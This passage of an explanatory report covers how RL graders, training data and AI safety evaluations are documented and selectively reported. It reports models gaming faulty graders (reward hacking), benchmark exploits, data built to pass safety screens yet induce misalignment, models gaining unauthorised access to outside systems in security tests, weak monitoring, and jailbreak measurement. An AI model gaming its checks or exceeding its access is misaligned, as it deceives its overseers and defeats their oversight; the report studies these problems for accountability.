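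Readers need to know a grader's version and settings as well as its name, just as a doctor needs to know which depression questionnaire a trial used and when. In one audit in the review, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the one in the key.

If errors strike at random, their effect on training is fairly easy to predict. In theory, they multiply the learning signal by

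*J* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

On the MATH-500 maths problems, a rule-based checker had no false positives and a 10.4% false negative rate, which gives a *J* of about 0.90. The language-model judge in the table has a *J* of about 0.50 on the same problems. A model trained with that judge should learn more slowly but still in the right direction. Experiments roughly support this, although random errors impair training much more for some models than for others.

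Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In one experiment, a grader for arithmetic tasks also rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. With another grader, a language model that could wrongly reward a stock opening phrase, 94% of the trained model's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:". A low error rate measured before training would give little warning of either result, because training makes the rewarded errors more frequent.

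The developer may not notice during training, because the grader's scores keep rising. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a simulation in which the grader accepted a growing share of answers, while the share that were correct eventually fell. The damage can also spread beyond the task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat its grader became misaligned more broadly.

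Some loopholes involve side effects that the grader doesn't check. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes a grader for a task that requires an agent to delete a database record. A programmer who read the grader's code reported that it would also accept an agent that deleted unrelated records. If a developer used that grader for training, it would not penalize careless deletion. The paper also describes BenchJack, an automated attack that achieved nearly perfect scores on 9 of 10 benchmarks without solving the tasks.

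### Grader errors that did little harm

Training with faulty graders doesn't always make models worse. Zhang trained two sets of small models on the same 250 programming tasks and registered the main comparison in advance. One set earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about 105 per task. After 400 training steps, the first set scored 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks. The upper limit of the estimated gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set beforehand as tolerable.

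The weak tests had still rewarded many bad programs. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger collection of tests, about 48% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as flaws in the larger collection. Zhang suggests that the models were repeating mistakes they already made before training rather than learning to exploit the tests. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by commercial standards, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

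The experiment also provides a way to document a grader using little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. An environment's maker could run the same check and publish the result for each task. The check requires a stricter set of tests, and it won't find tricks the model discovers later.

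### Overlap with the tests

If a developer doesn't disclose where an environment's tasks came from, a rise in test scores can be misleading. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

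One explanation is that the model's earlier training data included the test questions. Given the first 60% of each question, the model could reconstruct the rest for 55% of them, compared with 4% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree, and some attribute the gain to a quirk of the training method. But without a record of the model's earlier data, a buyer could easily credit an environment with an improvement that random rewards would also have produced.

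Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting list that would address many of these problems. Researchers would report the grader's identity, version and settings, and both of its error rates, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They would also report deliberate attempts to fool the grader, a more trustworthy score alongside the training score, and a check for overlap with test data. The list appeared in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether researchers will use it.

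### What is published and what stays private

Some open projects already disclose much of this. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a language model whose training environments were built as separate software packages with their own version numbers. The model's developers also run a public hub for such packages. A reader who knows the version can inspect the grader used in training. *RLVE* (2025) describes a suite of 400 environments and lists those in each training collection, the smallest of which contains only multiplication. The researchers kept 50 environments out of training for use as tests, and readers can easily check the lists for overlap between training and testing.

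There is little public evidence about how preference data and RL environments are documented for the leading commercial models. Developers build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist companies, and both have reasons to keep them secret. A rival could copy a published environment, and a published list of exploits might end up in a later model's training data and teach the model to use them. Environments also don't seem to have a widely used equivalent of the datasheet, so even a seller willing to document one would have to decide what to include.

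Academic research can't fill this gap yet. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Researchers have audited the graders of agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, but Gupta and Joshi found no study of what happens when a model trains with those graders.

A seller could give the buyer the known exploits and the error rate for each task in confidence, and publish only a summary. The work doesn't have to be expensive either. In one project in the review, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. In another, improving the graders of tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success at the real tasks. Large environments would cost more, but cost is probably not a good reason for a seller never to have measured the error rate.

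### Data that look harmless

Even a complete and honest description of a dataset may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic had Claude write training examples meant to pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after many attempts, mainly by disguising the bad behaviour as fiction or role-play. A datasheet for that dataset could truthfully state that every example had passed the screen. Claude could practise against the screen, so the result shows that such data are possible, but not how often they occur by accident.

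A dataset's source can matter even when its content looks irrelevant. In Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), *Subliminal Learning*, a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The researchers found that misalignment could spread the same way. Nobody reading the numbers would have seen anything wrong, so a datasheet should at least identify the model that generated the data.

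Small amounts of bad data can also have large effects. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained six models on another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat their grader during later reinforcement learning. A datasheet that described the solutions as 98.8% clean would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that they were safe to train on.

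A developer could also train a small model on the data and publish how it behaves. This would catch some problems that reading the data would miss, but how many depends on how good the tests are. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models trained on 6,000 examples with varying shares of incorrect ones. Misaligned behaviour appeared only once the incorrect share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. But an internal feature linked to misalignment was already active at 5%, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

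## What do published safety evaluations leave out?

Developers publish far more about their safety evaluations than about their training data, mostly in system cards. To judge a reassuring result, a reader needs to know why the developer chose that test, which other tests it ran, what configuration it tested, how uncertain the result is and what result would have caused concern. System cards usually contain some of this information, but they contain least about the other tests, where a developer could most easily report selectively.

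### What readers can find in a system card

OpenAI published the system card for its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 and revised the alignment section six days later. According to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the revision clarified which alignment tests the company built after training the model. It also clarified how training related to a honeypot evaluation, in which testers give a model a tempting chance to misbehave.

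It matters whether a test was written before or after training, because a developer can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on a test that already exists. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Gaming is a less likely explanation for a good score on a test written after training.

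OpenAI also warned that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent test runs. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300), so the test can't confidently rule out failure rates much below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a million similar uses would produce about 10,000 failures. Even this calculation assumes that real use resembles the test and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

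Developers sometimes explain why they chose a test. In the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI said it had introduced a set of difficult conversations because models were already scoring close to the maximum on its older tests. It built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and noted that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Without that note, a journalist could easily have quoted the error rate as the share of all conversations that go wrong.

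It can be harder to tell which configuration was tested, because one system card may cover several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of a single model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A low score on a biology test would therefore mean different things for each, so readers have to check which one Anthropic tested.

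Thresholds for concern can change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed these changes, as CONSORT would require of a trial, but anyone comparing the report with an earlier one has to check whether "below the threshold" still means the same thing.

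It can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

It is hard to tell from a system card what else the developer tested. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for registering AI evaluations, criticises recent cards from some of the largest developers for giving very limited information on why the developers chose the benchmarks they reported, whether they ran others, and why they tested some behaviours but not others. The cards also contained little about whether the test data overlapped with the training data.

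Developers mostly justified their choice of benchmarks by popularity. Popular benchmarks make models easier to compare, but there are many of them, so a developer could still pick the ones on which its model looks best. Carro and colleagues don't claim to have found a developer doing this, but they object that readers of the cards can't tell whether the results are representative or were chosen to flatter the model.

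### What STREAM covers

The most detailed reporting guideline for safety evaluations is STREAM, which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Like CONSORT, it addresses the quality of the report, not of the test. Its summary checklist has 28 questions in six groups, though some apply only to certain kinds of test.

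| Group | What the developer should report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test concerns; what result would rule that danger in or out; a sample question and response | Otherwise the developer can decide afterwards whether a score is worrying |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions; origin of the grading criteria; who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed | An overly strict grader can make a capable model look harmless |
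| Elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; techniques the testers used | A low score may mean only that the model refused or the testers made little effort |
| Performance | Average or maximum scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | One favourable run may not be typical |
| Comparison | How human participants were recruited and how they scored, or the reason for having none and another comparison | "Better than the average human" may refer to people with no training in biology |
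| Interpretation | Conclusions and the evidence for them; what would have disproved them, and whether this was pre-registered; near-term forecasts; time for review before release; disagreements | A confident conclusion may conceal a rushed or disputed judgement |

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. Somebody without a stake in the product would then have seen what is missing, whereas readers have to trust a drug company when it blacks out trade secrets in a protocol.

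The STREAM checklist would have helped with a problem that McCaslin and colleagues found in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice questions in a public benchmark about laboratory protocols with open-ended ones, to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but it meant that the new score was not directly comparable with published scores on the original. STREAM requires developers to state the question type and scoring method.

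In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and colleagues (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. They chose the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Each included useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on sample test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions. Reed helped write STREAM, so the comparison isn't an independent assessment of the standard, but it does suggest that developers could improve their reports a good deal just by including details that others already report.

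Reports from other companies contained much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers that July. It counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, described in considerable detail, and none for DeepSeek R1.

STREAM mainly covers benchmarks, which are sets of questions with automatic or expert scoring. Developers also run other tests, such as trials of whether a model helps novices plan an attack. STREAM offers only preliminary guidance on trials with human participants. The research group Epoch AI counted the biological risk evaluations in several model cards and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It judged that the developers gave too little detail about their other tests for readers to interpret the results. A guideline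 restricted to benchmarks would therefore miss more than half of Anthropic's tests, including the ones that most need explaining.

### Advice for every kind of evaluation

An international network of government AI institutes has published broader and looser advice. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists five things every evaluator should report at a minimum.

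- The purpose of the evaluation and the uses it is meant to represent. A test of ordinary users, who ask once, says little about attackers who rephrase a request hundreds of times.
- The method, including the data, the scoring rule and the reasons for choosing them. If a language model does the scoring, readers need its version and prompt, and an account of how far people checked its verdicts.
- The model or system under test, with its version, prompts and settings.
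- The limits of the result, including a confidence interval in almost every case. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better.
- Any conflict of interest, such as a business relationship with the developer.

The network recommends openness by default, except for dangerous test material, methods of breaking a model's safeguards, and questions that could leak into the training data of later models. It suggests that evaluators give the public a general description, share more with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and give developers the full details of any weakness. It thinks evaluators can substantially reduce the risk from leaked questions only by withholding a large part of the test set. So even an evaluator who follows the advice fully will often publish results that outsiders can't reproduce.

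### An audit of 100,000 results

Checklists take work to fill in, and many people skip them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Evaluation Cards* by building software that assembles a record for each result from existing databases. They reviewed 52 papers on good evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations, and grouped them into five stages: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance of the test, and publication.

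The software attaches four signals to a result: which settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. To make such comparisons possible, every score is labelled with exactly what was measured and who reported it. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes a score for accuracy on the advanced questions of a specific version of that benchmark, as reported by a specific organisation.

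Reuel and colleagues applied this documentation framework to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover AI evaluation in general, not only safety. At least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the sampling temperature, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same test, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the settings and the developers' records contained none. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the framework calls for.

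These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the software reads structured databases and may count a setting as missing if a developer mentioned it only in an appendix. That limitation is less likely to explain the finding that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, which leaves no second score to show whether the first was unusual. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

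Reuel and colleagues' framework includes pilot runs and commitments made before a test, but they deliberately left these out of the cards. Their software records only information likely to appear in published documents, and they assign the rest to registration systems. The institutes' advice doesn't call for a list of unreported tests either. STREAM goes further by requiring developers to report results under alternative conditions and state whether they pre-registered what would disprove their conclusions. But a developer could publish five tests that meet all of STREAM's requirements without mentioning a sixth.

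### Safety results with one half missing

Sparse reporting makes a result hard to interpret, but it isn't necessarily selective. An omission about safeguards could easily mislead readers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, and they call these safeguards mitigations. A test before mitigation measures what the model can do, while a test after mitigation measures what it will do for a user.

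Suppose a model can answer 70% of a set of questions about chemical weapons, and its safeguards block 85% of the questions regardless of difficulty. After mitigation, it will answer 10.5% (0.70 × 0.15). A much weaker model that can answer only 10.5% of the questions would get the same score with no safeguards. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the capable model's score returns to 70%, while the weaker model's stays at 10.5%. A reader who has seen only the scores after mitigation can't tell the two models apart.

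*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies did not report safety evaluation results from both before and after mitigation. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't clearly define the term or report results after mitigation. Google reported only results after mitigation for Gemini 1.5, as did Alibaba for Qwen-2.5. Meta wrote that it had tested Llama 3.1 and detected no "meaningful uplift" to malicious actors, but gave no figures. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

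Bowen and colleagues then measured both ability and compliance themselves for four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They rewrote the same questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
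|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky when judged only on ability, and o1 looks much like Gemini when judged only on compliance. Readers need both columns to see that GPT-4o combined high ability with weak safeguards. The test was a demonstration, not a full safety evaluation, and all four models are now old.

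The companies may have chosen which half to report based on different views of what a safety evaluation is for. They probably did not choose by looking at the results. Anthropic published the half that makes a model look more dangerous, which a company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to do.

The missing half has become more important since then. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, pointed out in 2025 that developers used to argue that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to say that their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology, and to rely on safeguards instead. When a developer makes that argument, readers mainly need evidence that the safeguards work.

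### The best of many versions

The clearest evidence that developers choose among results comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models on general quality rather than safety. Users compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there and disclose only the score they liked. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4.

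The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public couldn't try them.

That reply addresses fairness between companies better than it addresses accuracy. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value, or 10 points if the standard error is 5. Real versions differ in quality, so the top scorer also tends to be a better model, and new votes after its release will gradually correct a score inflated by chance. A safety evaluation in a system card usually gets no new data to correct it.

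McCaslin and colleagues cite the study as a warning that similar concerns might arise in future safety testing, but do not claim to have found them there. The incentive is at least as strong in safety testing, since a bad result could delay a release. A developer testing in private also has no leaderboard operator who knows how many versions it tried.

### Missing settings in academic papers

Academic researchers, who have no model to sell, also leave out much of the configuration. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They registered their main analyses in advance.

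Among papers whose full text was available, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. The date matters because the model behind a name such as "ChatGPT" keeps changing. Many recent models can also reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. In studies of such models, 21.2% of full papers and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed which setting the researchers had used. Even so, 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" as a whole instead of the particular models tested.

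The models tested were usually well behind the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap with an index of general ability on which Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The typical paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. For most papers, they had to estimate when testing took place. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates inflate the larger figure or researchers who report dates tend to use newer models.

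This is mostly evidence of incomplete reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why researchers chose the models they did, but suggest publication delays and lack of access as possible reasons. The missing details can still seriously mislead readers. Someone who reads that "AI" can't plan a dangerous experiment may not realise that the researchers tested a cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

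Companies seem to be disclosing less about their models. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they reveal. The average score fell from 58 to 40 between its last two releases.

### What outside reviewers have seen

Few outsiders can compare a developer's public safety case with the evidence behind it. METR did this for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version, which contained material Anthropic had withheld from the public.

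The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the withheld material also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

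Of the evidence on safety evaluations, this comes closest to showing selective reporting. A careful reader of the public report would have thought better of the monitoring than someone who saw everything. But Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. Details of what monitors miss could help an attacker, or end up in training data and teach a model what to avoid. Omitting examples for that reason wouldn't be selective reporting under the usual definition, even though it leaves readers with the same distorted picture.

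The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on the internal report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could not have noticed evaluations that Anthropic had left out of both versions. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Other reviews have been less open. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it could reasonably have disagreed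 with METR.

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It has also begun to state whether redactions affected its findings. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Such a statement takes one sentence and tells readers how much they are missing, though they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

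Outside testers can also lack enough evidence of their own. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its abilities. The model did too well for METR to set one, solving some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR concluded that the advance was roughly in line with the existing trend, based partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. It openly reported both the failure to set a limit and its partial reliance on the developer's evidence.

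### Tests that nobody outside knows about

None of this work shows a developer dropping a safety evaluation because of its result, which would be hard to show without the developer's records. The FDA can count missing trial results because sponsors register their trials, but there is no comparable list of AI evaluations. If a system card contains 40 evaluations, the developer may have run 40 or 400, so the unreported share could be zero or 90%.

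The database behind *Evaluation Cards* holds roughly 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which cover at most 2.8% of the about 3.7 million possible model-benchmark pairs. Most of the missing results are surely for tests that nobody had any reason to run, but some are for tests that a developer ran and didn't report, and an outsider can't tell which.

Developers keep records from which they could compile a list. In September 2026, Anthropic described a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, RL environments and other sources.

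Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests in which the model also had internet access. The company came across them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident. This suggests that even the developer had no reliable index of which tests it had run under which conditions. A dated entry for each evaluation would have made the search easier.

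A raw count of test runs would also mislead, because many are pilots, repeats after a software fault or quick checks during training. A useful list would separate these from the evaluations a developer planned to rely on when deciding whether to release a model. The developer would have to classify each run before seeing its results, because it could otherwise easily relabel a disappointing evaluation as a pilot.

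## How far can an evaluator's choices change a safety result?

Safety results often depend heavily on how the evaluator runs and scores the test, so a developer can gain by running many tests and publishing only the most favorable result.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model helps with serious crimes. The table gives two reasonable options for each of eight choices.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
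|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version about to be released | The version available when testing began |
| Prompt | The request alone | The request after a typical company's system prompt |
| Sampling | The most likely reply every time | The default setting, which varies the replies |
| Attempts | One reply per request | Ten replies, any of which can count as a failure |
| Tools | None | Web search and a program that runs code |
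| Scoring rule | Every reply that isn't a refusal is harmful | Only usable instructions are harmful |
| Refusals | Keep them in the total | Leave them out |
| Statistical model | Average over all requests | Average within each type of crime, then across types |

Some of these seemingly minor choices, such as whether to count refusals, can change the result substantially. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests and gives 5 harmful replies, its harmful rate is 5% with refusals included in the total and 12.5% without them.

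Eight choices with two options each make 2^8, or 256, versions of a test, because any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. With three options each, there are 6,561 versions. A drug company must recruit new patients to run another version of its trial, but an AI evaluator can often try another configuration in seconds and for pennies, as Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Long agent tasks cost much more.

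### What single choices can do

The number of attempts can matter more than the method being tested. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the first rate came from choosing the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the second from a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies very random. They got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests.

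Sampling also affects tests that use one reply per request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sent the same requests to fairly small models several times. On average, the models switched between refusing and complying on 7.8% of requests at the least random setting and 19.4% at a more random one.

Evaluators who use a language model as a judge also have to write its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) saved six models' replies to 400 requests and had one judge score the same replies under 12 prompts that were worded differently but used the same definition of harm. Depending on the wording, the judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, but only 3.2% to 5.2% of GPT-4.1's. Much of the variation came from requests involving copyrighted text, and verdicts on chemical and biological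 requests varied far less. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate.

Some automated scorers match human labels much better than others. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on 330 difficult replies. More than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench scorer counted as successful attacks were failures according to the human labels. The best scorer, JADES, counted 3.9% of failed attacks as successes.

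A scorer can also be equally accurate for two models and still make one look safer. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply with half of the harmful requests, and the scorer is right 80% of the time for both. It catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured compliance rate is 46%. For the second model, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%.

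The definition of failure can also favour one model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that 6.1% of GPT-OSS's replies in one test were gibberish, while Gemma produced almost none. But 14.1% of Gemma's replies were classed as neither refusals nor clearly harmful, a much higher share than for GPT-OSS. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore raises GPT-OSS's failure rate, while counting every answer that isn't a refusal mainly raises Gemma's.

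The choice of statistical model can affect the conclusion even when the data stay the same. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed one set of survey data on immigration and welfare in 4,392 ways. Pooling all the countries made a positive conclusion more likely (odds ratio 1.4), while adjusting for stable differences between countries made it less likely (0.75). Both confidence intervals excluded 1. An evaluator who pools several safety benchmarks has to make a similar choice.

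Evaluators can't always predict which choices will matter. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for models that handle both images and text, recorded a prediction that scores computed on two different graphics processors would nearly always agree to within 0.05, but only 37% to 41% did.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring to show what happens when such choices combine. In anchoring, people's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen. For example, someone who is first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 miles will usually guess a greater length than someone first asked about 500 miles.

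The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect, positive if estimates move towards it and negative if they move away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from strongly negative to above 1.

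A researcher could therefore have reported that language models share this human bias, that they don't, or that they have the opposite bias. The researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

Anchoring in language models could still be real despite the range of results. Some models may be more susceptible than others, and some questions may produce more anchoring. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and doesn't claim to settle the question. It shows how much freedom researchers have to choose a conclusion, but not how often they use that freedom.

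### When the scoring method creates the finding

Products often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that divides up tasks, runs tools or checks answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change safety scores. The study was registered in advance and used six leading models and 2,617 questions from four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refused the right requests. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 usable responses.

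Two of the scaffolds lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 percentage points on average, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand as negligible. A scaffold called map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the parts usually left out the answer options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions, four of five models regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth regained nothing. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore probably came from how the scaffold changed the questions.

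The format of a question affected results even without a scaffold. In a smaller experiment, models gave non-sycophantic answers to 33.7% of multiple-choice questions and 53.3% of open-ended versions of the same questions. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because a language model judged the open-ended answers while a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key.

The scoring method had its clearest effect on the refusal benchmark. The registered plan called for a language-model judge, but an earlier version of the paper had used a program that looked for keywords typical of refusals. Gringras compared the two methods on five exploratory findings and counted four that the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated. One change in DeepSeek's behaviour was −14.2 points with the keyword program and +3.6 with the judge. A measured rate of information leaks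 was 39.3% with the keyword program and 4.4% with the judge.

The judge could also be wrong. A second language model agreed with about 95% of the verdicts it rechecked, but two models can make the same mistakes.

The scoring of unreadable answers also affected the result. With one of the milder scaffolds, Gemini 3 Pro's safety score on the multiple-choice questions fell by 1.6 points if Gringras counted these answers as unsafe, but rose by 0.6 points if Gringras left them out.

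The main result was much more robust. Map-reduce lowered the overall score in all 18 versions of the primary analysis, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. But its effect differed widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. A developer using Opus could therefore mislead its customers by citing the pooled score, even though the figure is accurate.

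### The lowest of ten scores

An evaluator can get a misleading result even if none of their choices affects the model's behaviour. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests under each of ten configurations. If the evaluator tests 100 requests under each and reports only the lowest score, that score will probably be below 5% by chance.

Let *X* be the number of harmful replies in one test. The lowest of the ten counts is at least *k* only if all ten counts are at least *k*. The probability of this is P(*X* ≥ *k*)^10. Adding these probabilities for every *k* from 1 up gives the average lowest count.

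| *k* | Chance that one test has at least *k* harmful replies | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 28.4% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 56.4% | 0.3% |

The last column adds up to 1.97, and higher values of *k* add almost nothing. The evaluator will therefore report a rate of about 2% on average, less than half the true rate. Error bars would help somewhat, because the 95% interval for 2 harmful replies out of 100 is about 0.2% to 7%, but most readers will remember the 2%.

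The calculation assumes that the true rate is the same in every configuration and that the results are independent. They are probably not independent if the evaluator uses the same 100 requests each time. In the extreme case, five of the requests always get a harmful reply and the rest never do, so all ten scores are 5% and choosing the lowest makes no difference. Real tests probably fall between this case and full independence.

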